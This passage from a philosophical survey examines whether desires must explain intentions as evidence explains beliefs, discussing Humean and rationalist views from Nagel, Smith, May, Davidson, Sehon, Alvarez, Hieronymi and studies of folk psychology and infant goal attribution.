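Adding what Scanlon thinks is missing would not help either. Suppose the thought that silence is a reason to turn on a radio keeps interrupting the man's rest. He might still have no wish to turn one on, and might see a doctor about the thoughts. Similarly, the man with the computer advertisements might say that he is preoccupied with computers but doesn't want one, and would like to be rid of the preoccupation.

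People can also act intentionally when it doesn't seem to them that they have a reason to. In an example that Copp and Sobel take from Smith, a vain man walks out of his way to buy his paper at a newsstand with a mirror. He goes there to look at himself, but he would sincerely deny this, and deny that it seems to him that he has any reason to look in mirrors. Smith also cites perverse agents, who may be moved by considerations that seem to them to count against what they do.

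These objections are convincing against Scanlon's account of desire, and against any claim that all intentional action depends on seeing a reason. But they don't show that the thought of a reason can't move someone without a desire, and Copp and Sobel largely concede that it can. They accept that when a person acts because she recognises a reason, there is ordinarily no further "motivating element". They insist only that a full explanation must also mention that she is rational, which includes being disposed to do what she thinks she has reason to do. A Humean could call this disposition a desire, or could call it merely desire-like. Copp and Sobel regard the second option as a trivial verbal change to the Humean theory.

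The amendment matters for the argument about intention, because a standing readiness to act on one's judgements is very different from a desire to see one's sister. If the woman goes because she thinks she should, her readiness helps explain why that thought moves her, but it would equally have led her to stay at home if she had thought she should stay. Her reason for going this morning is her promise, and she could give that reason without reporting any desire.

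### Desires that follow from being moved

Thomas Nagel had already granted that every action involves a desire without granting that the desire explains it. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he distinguished desires that simply come to people, as hunger does, from "motivated" desires. Smith quotes Nagel's description of these as "arrived at by decision and after deliberation". Suppose it occurs to a man in May that his boiler may fail in January, so he arranges for someone to service it. It follows that he wanted to be warm in January, because we say this of anyone who acts on such a thought. But it doesn't follow that he already had this desire and that the thought moved him only with its help. We may be entitled to ascribe the desire to him just because the thought moved him.

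On Nagel's view, then, every intentional action can have a corresponding desire, even if there are some that no desire ultimately explains. This view fits rather well with the woman who keeps her promise. Since she is going, we can say that she wants to go, and still say that she is going because she promised.

Humeans can reply that even if someone's acting on a consideration entails that he had a desire, the desire may still have helped cause the action. In the same way, if a man has sunburn, it follows that the sun shone on him, and the sun also caused the burn. Smith's later view of deliberation likewise treats desire as a cause. He holds that a person who helps someone in need may think only about the need, but that a background desire, together with a belief, causes her to help.

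This reply shows that Nagel can't conclude that a desire does nothing merely because its presence follows from the action. However, we can find out whether someone has been in the sun without looking at his burn, such as by asking people who were on the beach with him. A Humean needs a similar way of identifying the desire. If the man's desire to be warm in January just consists in the thought of January having moved him, it can't also be what made the thought move him. If it is a separate state, there should be some sign of it besides what he did. Sometimes there is, as when the woman has been missing her sister for weeks, but in other cases the only evidence for the desire is the theory that there must be one.

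Nagel's view also allows the consideration to lead to a motivated desire, which then causes the action. That would suit Smith's three steps, but not a defender of the asymmetry who wants explanations of intentions to end with desires. Smith objects to Nagel's use of the word "motivated". He argues that if something motivates a desire, the person must have formed the desire for the sake of some goal, and that no belief can embody a goal. He thinks Nagel should have said that beliefs rationally explain some desires without motivating them. If he is right, the woman's judgement still explains her desire, which explains what she does.

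### Roberta and the textile workers

May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, turns this into a direct challenge to the Humean theory. He calls a desire "ultimate" if the person doesn't have it merely as a means to something else, and "motivated" if we can explain it in a way that makes sense of it from her point of view. Humeans hold that all ultimate desires are unmotivated, while rationalists hold that some are motivated. On this division, both sides can accept that a person who acts intentionally desires to do what she does, and that beliefs have the wrong direction of fit to be motives. They disagree about whether a belief can produce a new ultimate desire without relying on an existing one.

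May's main example, adapted from Stephen Darwall, is Roberta, a student who grew up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States. It shocks her, and she comes to believe she has a moral obligation to help. Because of this belief, she decides to spend a few hours a week promoting a boycott of a company that has used illegal methods against a union. If the Humeans are right, the belief could lead her to do this only by being a belief about how to satisfy a desire she already had.

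May thinks the most plausible candidate is a desire to do whatever is right. But we would normally suppose that Roberta wants to help the workers and thinks that helping them is right. It is less natural to suppose that she wants to help them only as a means to doing the right thing, whatever that may be. Smith had made the same objection to philosophers who think that moral judgements cannot motivate rational people on their own, and May uses it against Humeans. He also points out that people often explain their actions by citing only a belief. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said he did so simply because he thought it was the right thing to do.

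Neil Sinhababu has given the fullest Humean answer to this example. His version of the theory claims that action requires desire, and also that reasoning can give people new desires only if a desire is among its premises. May reports that Sinhababu thinks Roberta had a desire all along that other people not suffer, and that her shock and dismay at the film are evidence of it. May replies that Darwall's point was that a person like Roberta *could* lack any such desire, and that Humeans therefore have to explain why this is impossible.

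Sinhababu's account may well be true of many people who leave a cinema upset. If people don't mention a desire when they explain what they did, that is also only weak evidence that they had none. Copp and Sobel describe a father who breaks off a conversation with his wife and rushes out to stop their child from falling downstairs. It would be odd for him to add that he loves the child, but his love may still be part of why he ran. Crist could have left out a desire in the same way. May's burden-of-proof argument therefore gives only modest support to the view that beliefs often start chains of motivation.

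But the asymmetry is supposed to hold necessarily, so a single possible Roberta without a prior desire would refute it. Smith's three steps leave room for her, because they allow a belief to produce the desire. Sinhababu's second claim rules her out, but we need a reason to accept it. One could count Roberta's readiness to do what she judges right as a prior desire, but May warns against stretching the word "desire" to cover mere dispositions to pass from one state of mind to another. The warning seems fair, since a person needs some such disposition to draw any conclusion at all.

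### Beliefs with a desire's direction of fit

Roberta's belief produces a desire, but some philosophers think that certain beliefs are also desires, or at least function as desires. Smith objects that such "besires" are incoherent, but his objection doesn't apply to a state whose two directions of fit have different contents, as Gregory and, earlier, Bromwich proposed. For example, a woman who believes that adultery is wrong will give up the belief if she finds a decisive reason to think it false. While she holds it, the belief disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, not to make adultery wrong.

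Bromwich goes further, arguing that all beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. She describes a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is an endangered marine turtle. When a colleague asks whether she knew the turtle was endangered, Margot shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive anyone. Later she remarks that she didn't know any marine turtles were dying out. It is hard to see what her belief could consist in. Bromwich concludes that believing something partly consists in being disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true.

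This seems right about belief, but it doesn't show that a belief can give someone an end. If Margot did nod at her colleague's question, it would be because she was trying to answer it. Bromwich stipulates that Margot has no desire to be dishonest, which removes a desire that might have kept her from nodding, but not her ordinary interest in answering questions. Her belief would affect *how* she answered, just as the woman's belief about the departure board affects which platform she runs to. A belief that something is right is a better candidate for setting an end, since it is already about what to do. But then the belief's content matters, and Bromwich wanted to avoid treating moral beliefs as a special case.

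Smith also objects that depression can leave a person's moral judgements intact while removing her motivation to act on them. If the judgement and the motivation were one state, she couldn't lose one and keep the other. Bromwich replies that Smith gives no evidence that the judgements stay intact, and that studies of clinical depression find distorted thinking as well as lost motivation. The depressed person may therefore no longer fully make the judgement. So Smith's example doesn't settle the matter, although distorted thinking about oneself and the future needn't affect every moral belief.

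Depression is also a problem for Smith's own account. Some people with severe depression say that they badly want to do things but have no motivation to do them. If a desire is a disposition to act, they must be wrong about either the desire or the lack of motivation. A Humean can say that they have some motivation but it is too weak for them to notice. This is reasonable, since the vain man at the newsstand was also wrong about what moved him. But some Humeans also posit an unnoticed desire whenever someone seems to act on a belief alone. If they use both explanations whenever they need to, no possible case will count against their theory, and it becomes hard to see what it adds to the fact that Roberta acted.

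### Whether one notion of fit will do

Critics have also objected that no single conception of direction of fit supports every stage of Smith's argument that relies on the notion. Trying out the main conceptions shows why this objection has force.

Smith's third step holds on the dispositional conception, but only because "desire" there has its broad sense, which covers anything that disposes a person to bring about its content. If, as Bromwich thinks, a person's belief that he ought to visit his sister can dispose him to do so, this definition doesn't rule out counting the belief as a desire.

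In *Reason and Desire*, Smith describes fit differently, in terms of what is a *ground* for changing the belief or the world. The second step is most plausible on this description, since someone with a goal falls short if she doesn't achieve it. But it is then doubtful that all desires are like this, since a sudden urge to shout gives a person little or no ground for shouting. Intentions match the description much better than urges do, which suggests that having a goal is intending something.

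Archer's conception, on which fit depends on the inferences an attitude can enter into, would exclude besires more firmly, because no attitude could both support inferences, as statements do, and fail to support them, as commands do. But an idle wish that the snow would stop also fails to support inferences, and it needn't move anyone to act. So this conception separates desires from beliefs without showing why desires, rather than beliefs, should motivate.

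A defender of Smith could stop appealing to fit, define having a goal as being disposed to bring something about, and call this "desiring". That definition is fine, but it brings back the question of what such a desire explains.

### Simplicity

Some philosophers also defend the Humean theory as simpler than its rivals. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) finds this argument in several authors and takes its fullest statement from a 2017 book by Sinhababu. Sinhababu argues that everyone already accepts that beliefs and desires exist, and that opponents who add other motivational states have to credit people with further causal powers. If desires can account for everything, the Humean theory is better because it assumes less. He usually agrees with opponents that intentions and willpower are real, but says that the motivation they produce is just that of desire. He denies,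 however, that any beliefs have motivating power of their own.

A theory is simpler in this sense if it uses fewer *types* of thing. If people report a monster in Loch Ness, it is simpler to suppose that they saw logs, however many, than that they saw one monster. Similarly, Sinhababu's argument doesn't depend on how many desires a person has, only on whether they are all desires.

*How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* objects that some close rivals look at least as simple. Theories on which beliefs alone, or besires, cause actions need only one type of mental state, while the Humean theory needs two. Sinhababu can answer that these theories must still include ordinary desires, if only to explain hunger, so we should count the types that a whole psychology requires. But that doesn't help him much against May, whose rationalist accepts the same beliefs and desires as the Humean.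 The rationalist adds only that a belief can sometimes produce an ultimate desire, which is an extra causal power but not an extra kind of state.

Another doubt raised in the paper is whether a plausible version of the Humean theory would be very simple. In its usual form, the theory is that an action is an event caused by a desire and a belief, but it needs the further condition that they cause it "in the right way". Suppose a man wants to distract a rival, believes that spilling his drink would do it, and is so agitated by the idea that his hand shakes and he spills it. His desire and belief caused the spill, but he didn't spill the drink intentionally. Any theory on which mental states cause actions faces similar cases, so Humeans aren't alone in needing such a condition, but it makes their theory less simple than the slogan that a desire and a belief are enough.

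Simplicity helps us choose between two theories only when they explain the facts about equally well, and critics of the Humean theory dispute that it explains Roberta or the promise-keeper as well as its rivals do. Even if it does, its simplicity makes it more likely that people's intentions in fact begin with desires, but doesn't show that they have to. Someone who expected to find a prior desire in Roberta might look into her history and find that she had none.

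## Whether citing a purpose is citing a desire

If someone asks the woman on the platform why she is catching the 7.40, she might say "Because I want to see my sister" or just "To see my sister." The difference hardly matters in conversation. The argument for an asymmetry between intention and belief treats the two answers as the same explanation, because it infers from her having an end that a desire explains her intention. But the first answer mentions a state of mind, while the second mentions only a visit that hasn't happened yet and might not happen.

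### Davidson's primary reasons

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus, and many philosophers now regard his view as obviously true.

Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason has a pair of attitudes, which he called her primary reason. She has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, and she believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. For example, the woman favours doing whatever will get her to her sister, and believes that boarding the 7.40 will. The pair both causes her action and rationalises it, which means that it shows what she saw in acting that way. Strictly, a standing attitude can't cause anything by itself. The cause has to be an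 event, such as the onset of one of the attitudes, as Luca Ferrero explains in *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson's views.

Davidson's pro attitudes include urges and passing fancies, but also moral views, aesthetic principles and a sense of duty. So the woman who travels only because she promised also has a pro attitude, which is a desire in the broad sense. Davidson didn't think people had to mention such attitudes when explaining their actions. A man who pours his friend a drink can explain this by saying "It will soothe your nerves" just as well as by saying that he wants to soothe them. Davidson thought the first remark, made as an explanation, implies the second.

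Davidson also noticed that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions. The man's wanting the light on is his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler.

This account doesn't yet show that a desire explains every intention, because in 1963 Davidson did not treat intentions as states of mind in their own right. He later treated them as a kind of judgement. A defender of the asymmetry has to extend the early account differently, by holding that the primary reason causes an intention, which then leads to the action.

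### Two reasons and one train

Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman has an umbrella to return to a shop near her sister's house. She knows that the 7.40 would take her there, and she wants to be rid of the umbrella, but this morning she is going only to see her sister. Either aim would make sense of her catching the train. Davidson asked what makes it true that she is catching it *because* of one aim and not the other, and answered that only one of them caused her to.

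In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts describes a demand to connect a person's reasons with what she actually does as well as with what she ought to do. Critics have long complained that philosophers who reject the causal theory cannot meet this demand, and that they attack the theory instead of offering one of their own.

The challenge is a good one, but it isn't specific to desires. The woman may also have two pieces of evidence that her train will be late. The board shows a delay, and the platform is unusually crowded, which she has noticed without making anything of it. She believes the train will be late because of the board. Something must make this explanation true as well, perhaps the fact that seeing the board caused her belief. Nobody concludes that a desire must have been one of the causes. So if Davidson is right about "because", the woman's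 intention has a cause, but the cause could be her realising that a visit would cheer her sister up. To show that there must also be a desire, a Humean needs another argument, such as Smith's argument about goals.

### The climber

Causal theorists have to deal with cases like that of the man whose agitation makes him spill his drink, and Davidson himself described one in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls, though the climber didn't let go intentionally. Brewer says that the climber has a reason for doing what he does, but that it would be at best misleading to give it as the reason why he does it. Philosophers call such causal chains "deviant".

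Davidson despaired of saying what it takes for attitudes to cause an action in the right way. Ferrero doesn't think this threatens Davidson's position, since Davidson never expected to reduce psychological notions to purely causal ones. But it does make Davidson's challenge less damaging to his opponents. He asked them what "because" adds to the fact that someone had a reason. His own answer is that it adds the right kind of causation, which he can identify only as the kind present when people act for reasons.

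A desire can also cause an intention in the wrong way. Suppose the climber's wish to be rid of his partner horrifies him so much that he resolves to hold on until help comes. The wish helps to explain his intention, but he doesn't form the intention in order to satisfy the wish. So even if a desire helped to explain every intention, a defender of the asymmetry would have to add that the desire is for the end for which the person intends to act, and that it explains the intention by way of that end.

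### Explaining by the end alone

George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon think that someone who says "in order to see her sister" names what the woman is aiming at and doesn't report an inner cause. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, a set of lecture notes, gives the following formula, where φ is something a person might do:

A intentionally φs ⟷ ∃x (A φs in order to x)

The thesis is that a person does something intentionally if and only if she does it in order to do something. As the notes point out, Davidson could accept this and then analyse "in order to" as causation, in the right way, by beliefs and desires. Wilson disagrees with him partly about whether that analysis is possible.

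Sehon's *Teleological Realism* (2005) develops the non-causal view in detail. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, sets out its two main principles: agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and their goals are of value given their circumstances, what they know, and their other attitudes. Sehon uses these principles to decide what has goals. He thinks a heat-seeking missile doesn't and a wasp almost certainly doesn't, because we can explain what they do without supposing that anything is of value to them. He thinks a cat does, because it makes sense to say that being fed or let outside is of value from the cat's perspective.

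Sehon answers Davidson's challenge by asking what the person would have done if her goals had required different actions. His later book *Free Will and Action Explanation* uses the same idea. If someone is doing one thing to achieve a goal, then, other things being equal, she would have done something else if the goal had required it. So if the woman's sister had moved to a town on another line, she would have taken a different train and left the umbrella at home. Sehon thinks such claims are true because of what the woman is aiming at, and that they don't describe causes.

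People often find out someone's purpose by asking what she would do if circumstances were different, but this method can go wrong when one goal matters more to her than another. Suppose a woman is travelling to see her sister, and a rich aunt lives in the same town. The woman cares more about her aunt's will than about her sister, and she knows that the aunt likes her to visit the town, but this morning she is going purely for her sister's sake. She would stay at home if the trip were going to offend the aunt, and she would go if it were going to please the aunt and annoy the sister. From these answers, we would wrongly conclude that she is going for the money. We could ask instead whether she would turn back if her sister rang to say she was out, but she might then remember the aunt and carry on with a new purpose. A causal theorist can easily describe the case by saying that the thought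 of the aunt's will played no part in getting her to the station.

Sehon could reply that the counterfactuals are only evidence of her purpose, and that her having that purpose is a basic fact. In a passage Stoutland quotes, he does call the most basic teleological facts "irreducible and primitive". This position is consistent, but with it Sehon doesn't explain what the "because" consists in, and Davidson doesn't fully explain it either.

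Alfred Mele has objected to non-causal views with the example of Norm, who sets out to climb a ladder. Martians secretly block the signals from his brain to his muscles and move his body as he had planned. His movement up the ladder suits his goal, but he doesn't seem to be climbing it. Sehon's counterfactuals help if the Martians would have kept moving Norm upwards after he changed his mind. If they would have followed every change of plan, it is less clear that he isn't climbing, since they are doing much the same job as his nerves. But it is hard to explain the difference between these versions without saying that in one of them Norm's plans control the movements, which is a causal claim.

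Carl Ginet answers Davidson differently. When the woman boards the train, she intends to get to her sister by boarding it, and she has no such intention about the umbrella. According to Ginet, this settles which reason she is acting on, whether or not the intention causes anything, though one can doubt that an intention that causes nothing would be enough. On his account, a person's intention determines which of her desires she acts on, whereas the argument for the asymmetry needs a desire to explain the intention.

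The causal theorists seem to have the stronger case, because cases like Norm's are hard to describe without mentioning causes. But even if explanations that cite purposes are causal, it doesn't follow that purposes are desires. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, argues that the reasons that causally explain actions are usually facts about the world. He compares them to the distance between two bodies, which helps to explain the force between them although gravity does the pulling. Similarly, the fact that a shop sells milk can help to explain why someone walks there.

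Stout's main example is a football referee who should blow the final whistle when 90 minutes have passed. If the rule told him to blow when he *believed* that 90 minutes had passed, then blowing after 85 minutes because of a faulty watch wouldn't be a mistake. This makes it plausible that he responds to the time and not to his own state of mind. But the time can't explain a whistle blown after 85 minutes. Stout answers that the referee was working on the assumption that 90 minutes had passed, and that his belief is a fact about how he was working, not something he responded to. Stout mentions desires only in passing, but one could treat them the same way. The woman's desire to see her sister would then be part of how she is working this morning, not something she takes into account.

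### Waving back

Stoutland makes two objections to Sehon that also bear on the asymmetry. One is that people often act for reasons that aren't goals. A man may wave back at a friend across the street because the friend waved, without trying to achieve anything further. When a child has fallen off her bicycle, someone may comfort her because she needs comforting. Stoutland accepts that one could restate these explanations in terms of means and ends, but thinks this would distort them.

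He also objects that Sehon confuses describing an action with explaining it. When we say that the man was waving, and not stretching or swatting a fly, we say what he intended by moving his arm. This description is teleological, and we need it before we can ask for his reasons. But it doesn't give his reason, which was that his friend had waved. If he had waved to stop a taxi, the explanation would have mentioned a purpose too.

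Sehon could answer that the man waved in order to greet his friend. This seems true, but it adds little to what we knew from seeing him wave back. If Stoutland is right, it can be a mistake to explain an intention by its end, even if everyone who intends something has an end. "She waved at me" explains in much the same way as "The board shows a delay," since in both cases the person mentions a fact without mentioning his own state of mind.

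A Humean will say that the man must have wanted to be friendly, or he would have ignored the wave. Perhaps he did want to be friendly. But the woman would also have ignored the departure board if she didn't trust such boards, and we don't usually take this to show that her reason for her belief is a fact about herself.

### Wanting as a condition

Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, argues more generally that desires are not normally the reasons for which people act, even if we use "desire" broadly. She takes a person's reason to be whatever makes the action seem right or appealing to him. If a man sells his car because this will save him money, the saving counts in favour of selling it, but neither his wanting to sell it nor his wanting to save money does.

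People say things like "My reason for running was that I wanted to catch the train." Alvarez thinks they are stating a goal, and points out that it follows that they ran in order to catch the train. If someone says that his reason for running was that he was late, we can't rephrase this with "in order to" in the same way.

The hardest case for Alvarez is a desire that has become a nuisance. At a lecture, someone wants so badly to remove a loose thread from the jacket in front of him that he can't listen. He eventually removes it. Alvarez says his reason was that he would then be able to concentrate, not simply that he wanted to remove the thread. In her view, people who do something just because they feel like it don't act for a reason at all, although we can explain what they do by saying that they felt like it. This reply depends partly on her definitions, since she counts an action as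 intentional only if the person does it for a reason.

She also distinguishes a person's desiring something from the thing desired, because we use the noun "desire" for both. The thing a woman desires, such as becoming a barrister, can be her goal in studying. Her desiring it is a state of being motivated, and Alvarez denies that this state also motivates her. Alvarez compares the word "healthy", which we apply to exercise because it promotes health and to people because they have it.

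Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, thinks that part of the dispute with Humeans is verbal. Smith uses "motivating reason" for the desire and belief that explain goal-directed behaviour, and he can agree that the person acts on a consideration such as the saving. But Darwall thinks that Humeans pay too little attention to the difference between having a goal and taking something as a reason. It seems that a creature can pursue a goal without acting for a reason. A dog pulling towards the sister's gate has a goal, and the woman holding the lead may have the same one. If she also thinks that her sister could do with some company, and is going because of that, she is taking something as a reason. According to Darwall, we need to attribute this state to people, and not just a goal, to make sense of their behaviour as action.

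None of this refutes the claim that a desire explains every intention. Something can explain what a person does without being their reason for doing it. Alvarez accepts that when people explain intentional actions, they often, and perhaps always, refer to what the agent wanted. So the woman's wanting to see her sister may well be part of why she is going.

However, this creates a difficulty for the asymmetry, which was supposed to be about people's own reasons. Its defenders have to set aside the woman who believes that her train will be late because she hopes it will, since her hope isn't her reason for believing it. But then they can't count her desire to see her sister if that isn't her reason for intending to catch the train either. If they consider only people's own reasons, they will find facts such as the delay on the board and the sister's loneliness, and including everything that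 explains a belief or intention will sometimes reveal desires behind beliefs too.

Alvarez does leave them a better position. She says that the prospect of saving money motivates only people who want to save money, and that the saving can be their reason only if they have this want. Evidence doesn't seem to depend on such a condition. A passenger who reads on the board that the train is late can come to believe it whether he is longing to get to work or dreading it. So perhaps a fact can move someone to intend something only if she has a suitable desire, whereas evidence can move her to believe something without one. This seems to be the most defensible form of the asymmetry, but it still requires a reason to think that she has the desire before the fact moves her. Otherwise wanting to save money may just consist in treating the saving as a reason, which was the difficulty Nagel raised about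 the man and his boiler.

### Omelettes and fragile glasses

Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), draws attention to explanations that mention neither a desire nor a result. If you ask a cook why he is breaking eggs, he may say "Because I'm making an omelette." He explains one action as part of a larger action already under way. His answer can be true even if the pan later catches fire and he never finishes the omelette, so the explanation doesn't depend on a future event. Thompson takes explanations of this kind to be more basic than those that mention wanting. In his view, "I want to make an omelette" belongs with these more basic explanations and doesn't describe an underlying mechanism that makes them true.

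The woman could likewise say that she is hurrying because she is catching a train, and that she is catching a train because she is visiting her sister. This kind of explanation works less well while she is still in bed. She can say "I'm visiting my sister tomorrow", but so far she has only settled on going, and that is what needs explaining.

A Humean could object that nobody makes an omelette intentionally without wanting to, at least in the broad sense, so the cook has implied that he has a desire. This is right, but it doesn't show that the desire explains why he is breaking the eggs. The desire may follow from what he is doing, as Nagel suggested. A more serious limit to citing a purpose is that we can then ask why he is making an omelette. He may say that he is making lunch, but eventually he will mention something that isn't part of any larger action, and he may then say that he is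 hungry.

John Hyman gives desires a larger role. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), he argues that desires are dispositions, and that we explain actions by desires in much the way we explain other events by dispositions. If a glass breaks when someone drops it, we can say it broke because it was fragile. This explanation is causal even though fragility isn't an event. Hyman thinks both sides in the debate over whether reasons are causes went wrong because they misunderstood dispositions.

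This also makes the climber's case less mysterious. A disposition can cause an event without being manifested in it. Suppose a nurse knows that a pill dissolves easily, and crushes it so that nobody can slip it into a drink. The pill breaks up partly because it is soluble, but its breaking up doesn't manifest its solubility, as dissolving would. In the same way, the climber's desire leads to his loosening his hold, but his trembling hands don't manifest the desire, as opening them to drop his partner would. We still don't have a definition of "the right way" that avoids the notion of purpose, because a desire seems to be, by its nature, something people act on for the sake of an end. But the problem isn't peculiar to actions, since it also arises for dispositions like solubility.

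Hyman's account shows how a desire could explain an intention. If the woman has been missing her sister for weeks, looking at old photographs and checking train times, then her decision to go is one more sign of the same desire, and saying that she wants to see her sister connects the decision with the other signs. It doesn't follow that every intention has such a history. If she is going only because she promised, there may be no photographs and no longing, and her disposition to visit may have begun when she made up her mind.

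### How people explain what others do

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily say, which psychologists have studied. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle 1997) summarises several experiments Malle ran with Joshua Knobe. People who rated how intentional 20 behaviours were agreed very closely, whether or not they were given a definition of "intentional". Asked what it means to do something intentionally, people reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. Malle and Knobe concluded that people think someone intends an action only if they think she has a suitable desire and belief.

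Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the experiment with the 20 pieces of behaviour. People in their two samples, of 46 and 817, again agreed closely about which behaviour was intentional, whether or not they were given a definition. This is good evidence that people share a concept of doing something intentionally, but it doesn't add to the evidence that the concept involves desire, which came from asking people for definitions.

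Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, gave 206 undergraduates sentences with missing verbs and asked them to choose from three desire verbs ("want", "hope" and "need") and three intention verbs ("plan", "intend" and "decide"). One item left out the verb for Carl's attitude towards showing his relatives that he is generous, and continued "so he _____ to make a large charity donation". For showing his generosity, 64% chose a desire verb, and for the donation, 97% chose an intention verb. Only 43% chose an intention verb for the donation when the sentence said instead that Carl didn't know much about charities, which suggested that he was still thinking. The students seem to have thought of desires as inputs to a person's reasoning and intentions as its outputs, as the argument for the asymmetry requires.

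But they could not use any of the six verbs to say that Carl thought he *should* show his relatives something, or had promised to. In a similar item about Beth, who is in a dire financial situation, 91% chose a desire verb for her attitude to making a lot of money fast, but 61% of the whole group chose "need" and only 30% chose "want" or "hope". Someone may need money without wanting it, just as a plant needs water.

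Malle and Knobe also sampled newspapers and magazines, and found that what people intended, planned or decided concerned themselves in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped. One can want an athlete to win, but "intend" sounds odd there. That people mention desires when they explain actions could be partly because many ends, such as the athlete's winning, aren't things the person does, so "want" fits them better. Malle and Knobe themselves suggest that desires are more informative, because it seldom helps to hear that someone did something because she intended to.

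It is also hard to use such research to decide whether citing a purpose is citing a desire. When someone explains that Anne waters her plants twice a day "so they grow faster", Malle counts this as giving a desire with the words "she wants" left out. Sehon would say that it names an end and that nothing is missing. If researchers count every answer of this form as a mention of desire, their totals can't show whether Malle or Sehon is right. Even if everyone believed that desires lie behind all intentions, they could all be wrong. Malle and Knobe say that they are setting aside the question of what desires and intentions really are.

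Experiments with infants suggest otherwise. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. Once the infants had grown bored, the researchers took the barrier away and showed them the small circle either making the same jump or going straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants who had first watched the jump when the barrier wasn't in the way showed no such preference. In experiments published in 1999, the researchers found the effect at nine months but not at six.

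Gergely and Csibra think the infants expected the circle to reach its goal in the most efficient way the situation allowed. To expect this, an infant has to keep track of the goal, the movement and the obstacle, but doesn't have to think the circle wants anything. On their view, children understand actions in terms of ends first, and only later in terms of beliefs and desires. The looking times fit this view but don't establish it, since an infant who did think the circle wanted to reach the other circle would also expect it to go straight there.

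If Gergely and Csibra are right, people can understand "to see my sister" without the concept of a desire, and the phrase needn't be short for "because I want to see my sister". Having an end could still consist in having a desire, just as water contains hydrogen even though children know what water is long before they have heard of hydrogen. Infants also saw purposes in the circles on the screen, which had none, so the ease with which they see purposes doesn't show that they see them correctly.

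## Intention and belief as judgements

The woman on the platform may explain her intention by saying "My sister's lonely" or "I promised." Perhaps she formed her intention from that consideration much as she formed her belief about the train from the departure board, by making up her mind. Several philosophers have held that intending and believing both consist in judging something, or settling a question, in light of reasons. They disagree about what a person judges when she forms an intention and about how large a role desire plays.

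### Davidson's all-out judgements

Davidson reached his version in two stages. In a 1969 essay, he distinguished three kinds of judgement people make when deciding what to do, which Ferrero sets out in his chapter on Davidson. Suppose the woman is deciding whether to visit her sister or spend the day in bed. She judges that going is desirable in so far as it would cheer her sister up, and that staying is desirable in so far as she is tired. These "prima facie" judgements don't conflict, because each is about one respect in which an action is desirable. She then weighs them and judges that going is desirable, all things considered. Here "all things" means only the considerations she has in view and thinks relevant, and the judgement is still conditional on them. Finally, she drops the condition and judges outright that going is desirable, which Davidson called an all-out judgement. He described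 reasoning that stops earlier as "practical only in its subject, not in its issue", because he thought that only an all-out judgement leads to action.

In 1978, Davidson identified intentions with all-out judgements. If a woman can act at once, the judgement may just be the action, but if the action is in the future, the judgement is her intention. This raises a puzzle if she intends to take a trip tomorrow, because the trip doesn't exist yet and she can't single it out to approve of it. Davidson answered that she approves of any trip tomorrow that she expects to be able to make, given her beliefs about what tomorrow will be like. She needn't approve of going if her sister turns up at her door during the night, but she doesn't expect that, so her intention needn't include an exception for it.

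Davidson considered identifying intentions with desires but rejected the idea. In his view, to want something is to judge it desirable in some respect, and it isn't reasonable to do something just because it has one desirable feature. The person must also judge that this feature is enough to act on. Desires therefore supply the premises of practical reasoning, and the intention is its conclusion.

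A defender of the asymmetry could accept all this and say that intentions still start from desires. But Davidson's desires are now judgements that something is good in some respect, and they include the woman's thought that she owes her sister a visit. Intention and belief would then differ in the sort of judgement they rest on. Treating desires as judgements also leaves out some urges that the 1963 account included, since, as Ferrero points out, an urge needn't involve any evaluation.

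### Settling whether to act

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon calls belief and intention "judgement-sensitive" attitudes. An attitude is judgement-sensitive if an ideally rational person would come to have it whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it if she judged that there wasn't. Fear and admiration are also judgement-sensitive, but hunger isn't, because even a perfectly rational person would stay hungry after concluding that she had no reason to be. Scanlon's definition doesn't imply that ordinary people's beliefs and intentions always follow their judgements.

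On Scanlon's account, a person judges that she has sufficient reason and then forms the attitude. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, does not separate these steps. She takes a reason to be a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone treats as bearing on it. The display on the board bears on whether the train will be late, and the promise bears on whether to go. A woman who takes the display to settle whether the train will be late thereby believes that it will be. If she takes her promise to settle whether to go, she thereby intends to go. In taking the promise to settle the question, she treats it as a conclusive reason, which is different from believing that it is one.

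Hieronymi uses this idea to explain actions. Suppose Erin leaves a room because she thinks a meeting is over, when it isn't. This raises the same difficulty as Stout's referee with the faulty watch, because her reason for leaving was that the meeting was over, which is false and so can't explain why she left. Hieronymi answers that Erin took the supposed end of the meeting to settle the question of whether to leave, in doing so intended to leave, and carried out that intention by leaving. This explanation is true even though the meeting wasn't over, and it includes Erin's reason as something she treated as a reason.

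This explanation replaces Davidson's pair of a desire and a belief. It also meets his challenge about the woman who has two reasons to catch the train, seeing her sister and returning an umbrella, because she took only the first to settle whether to catch it. It rules out Davidson's climber because his hands slackened before he had settled whether to let go.

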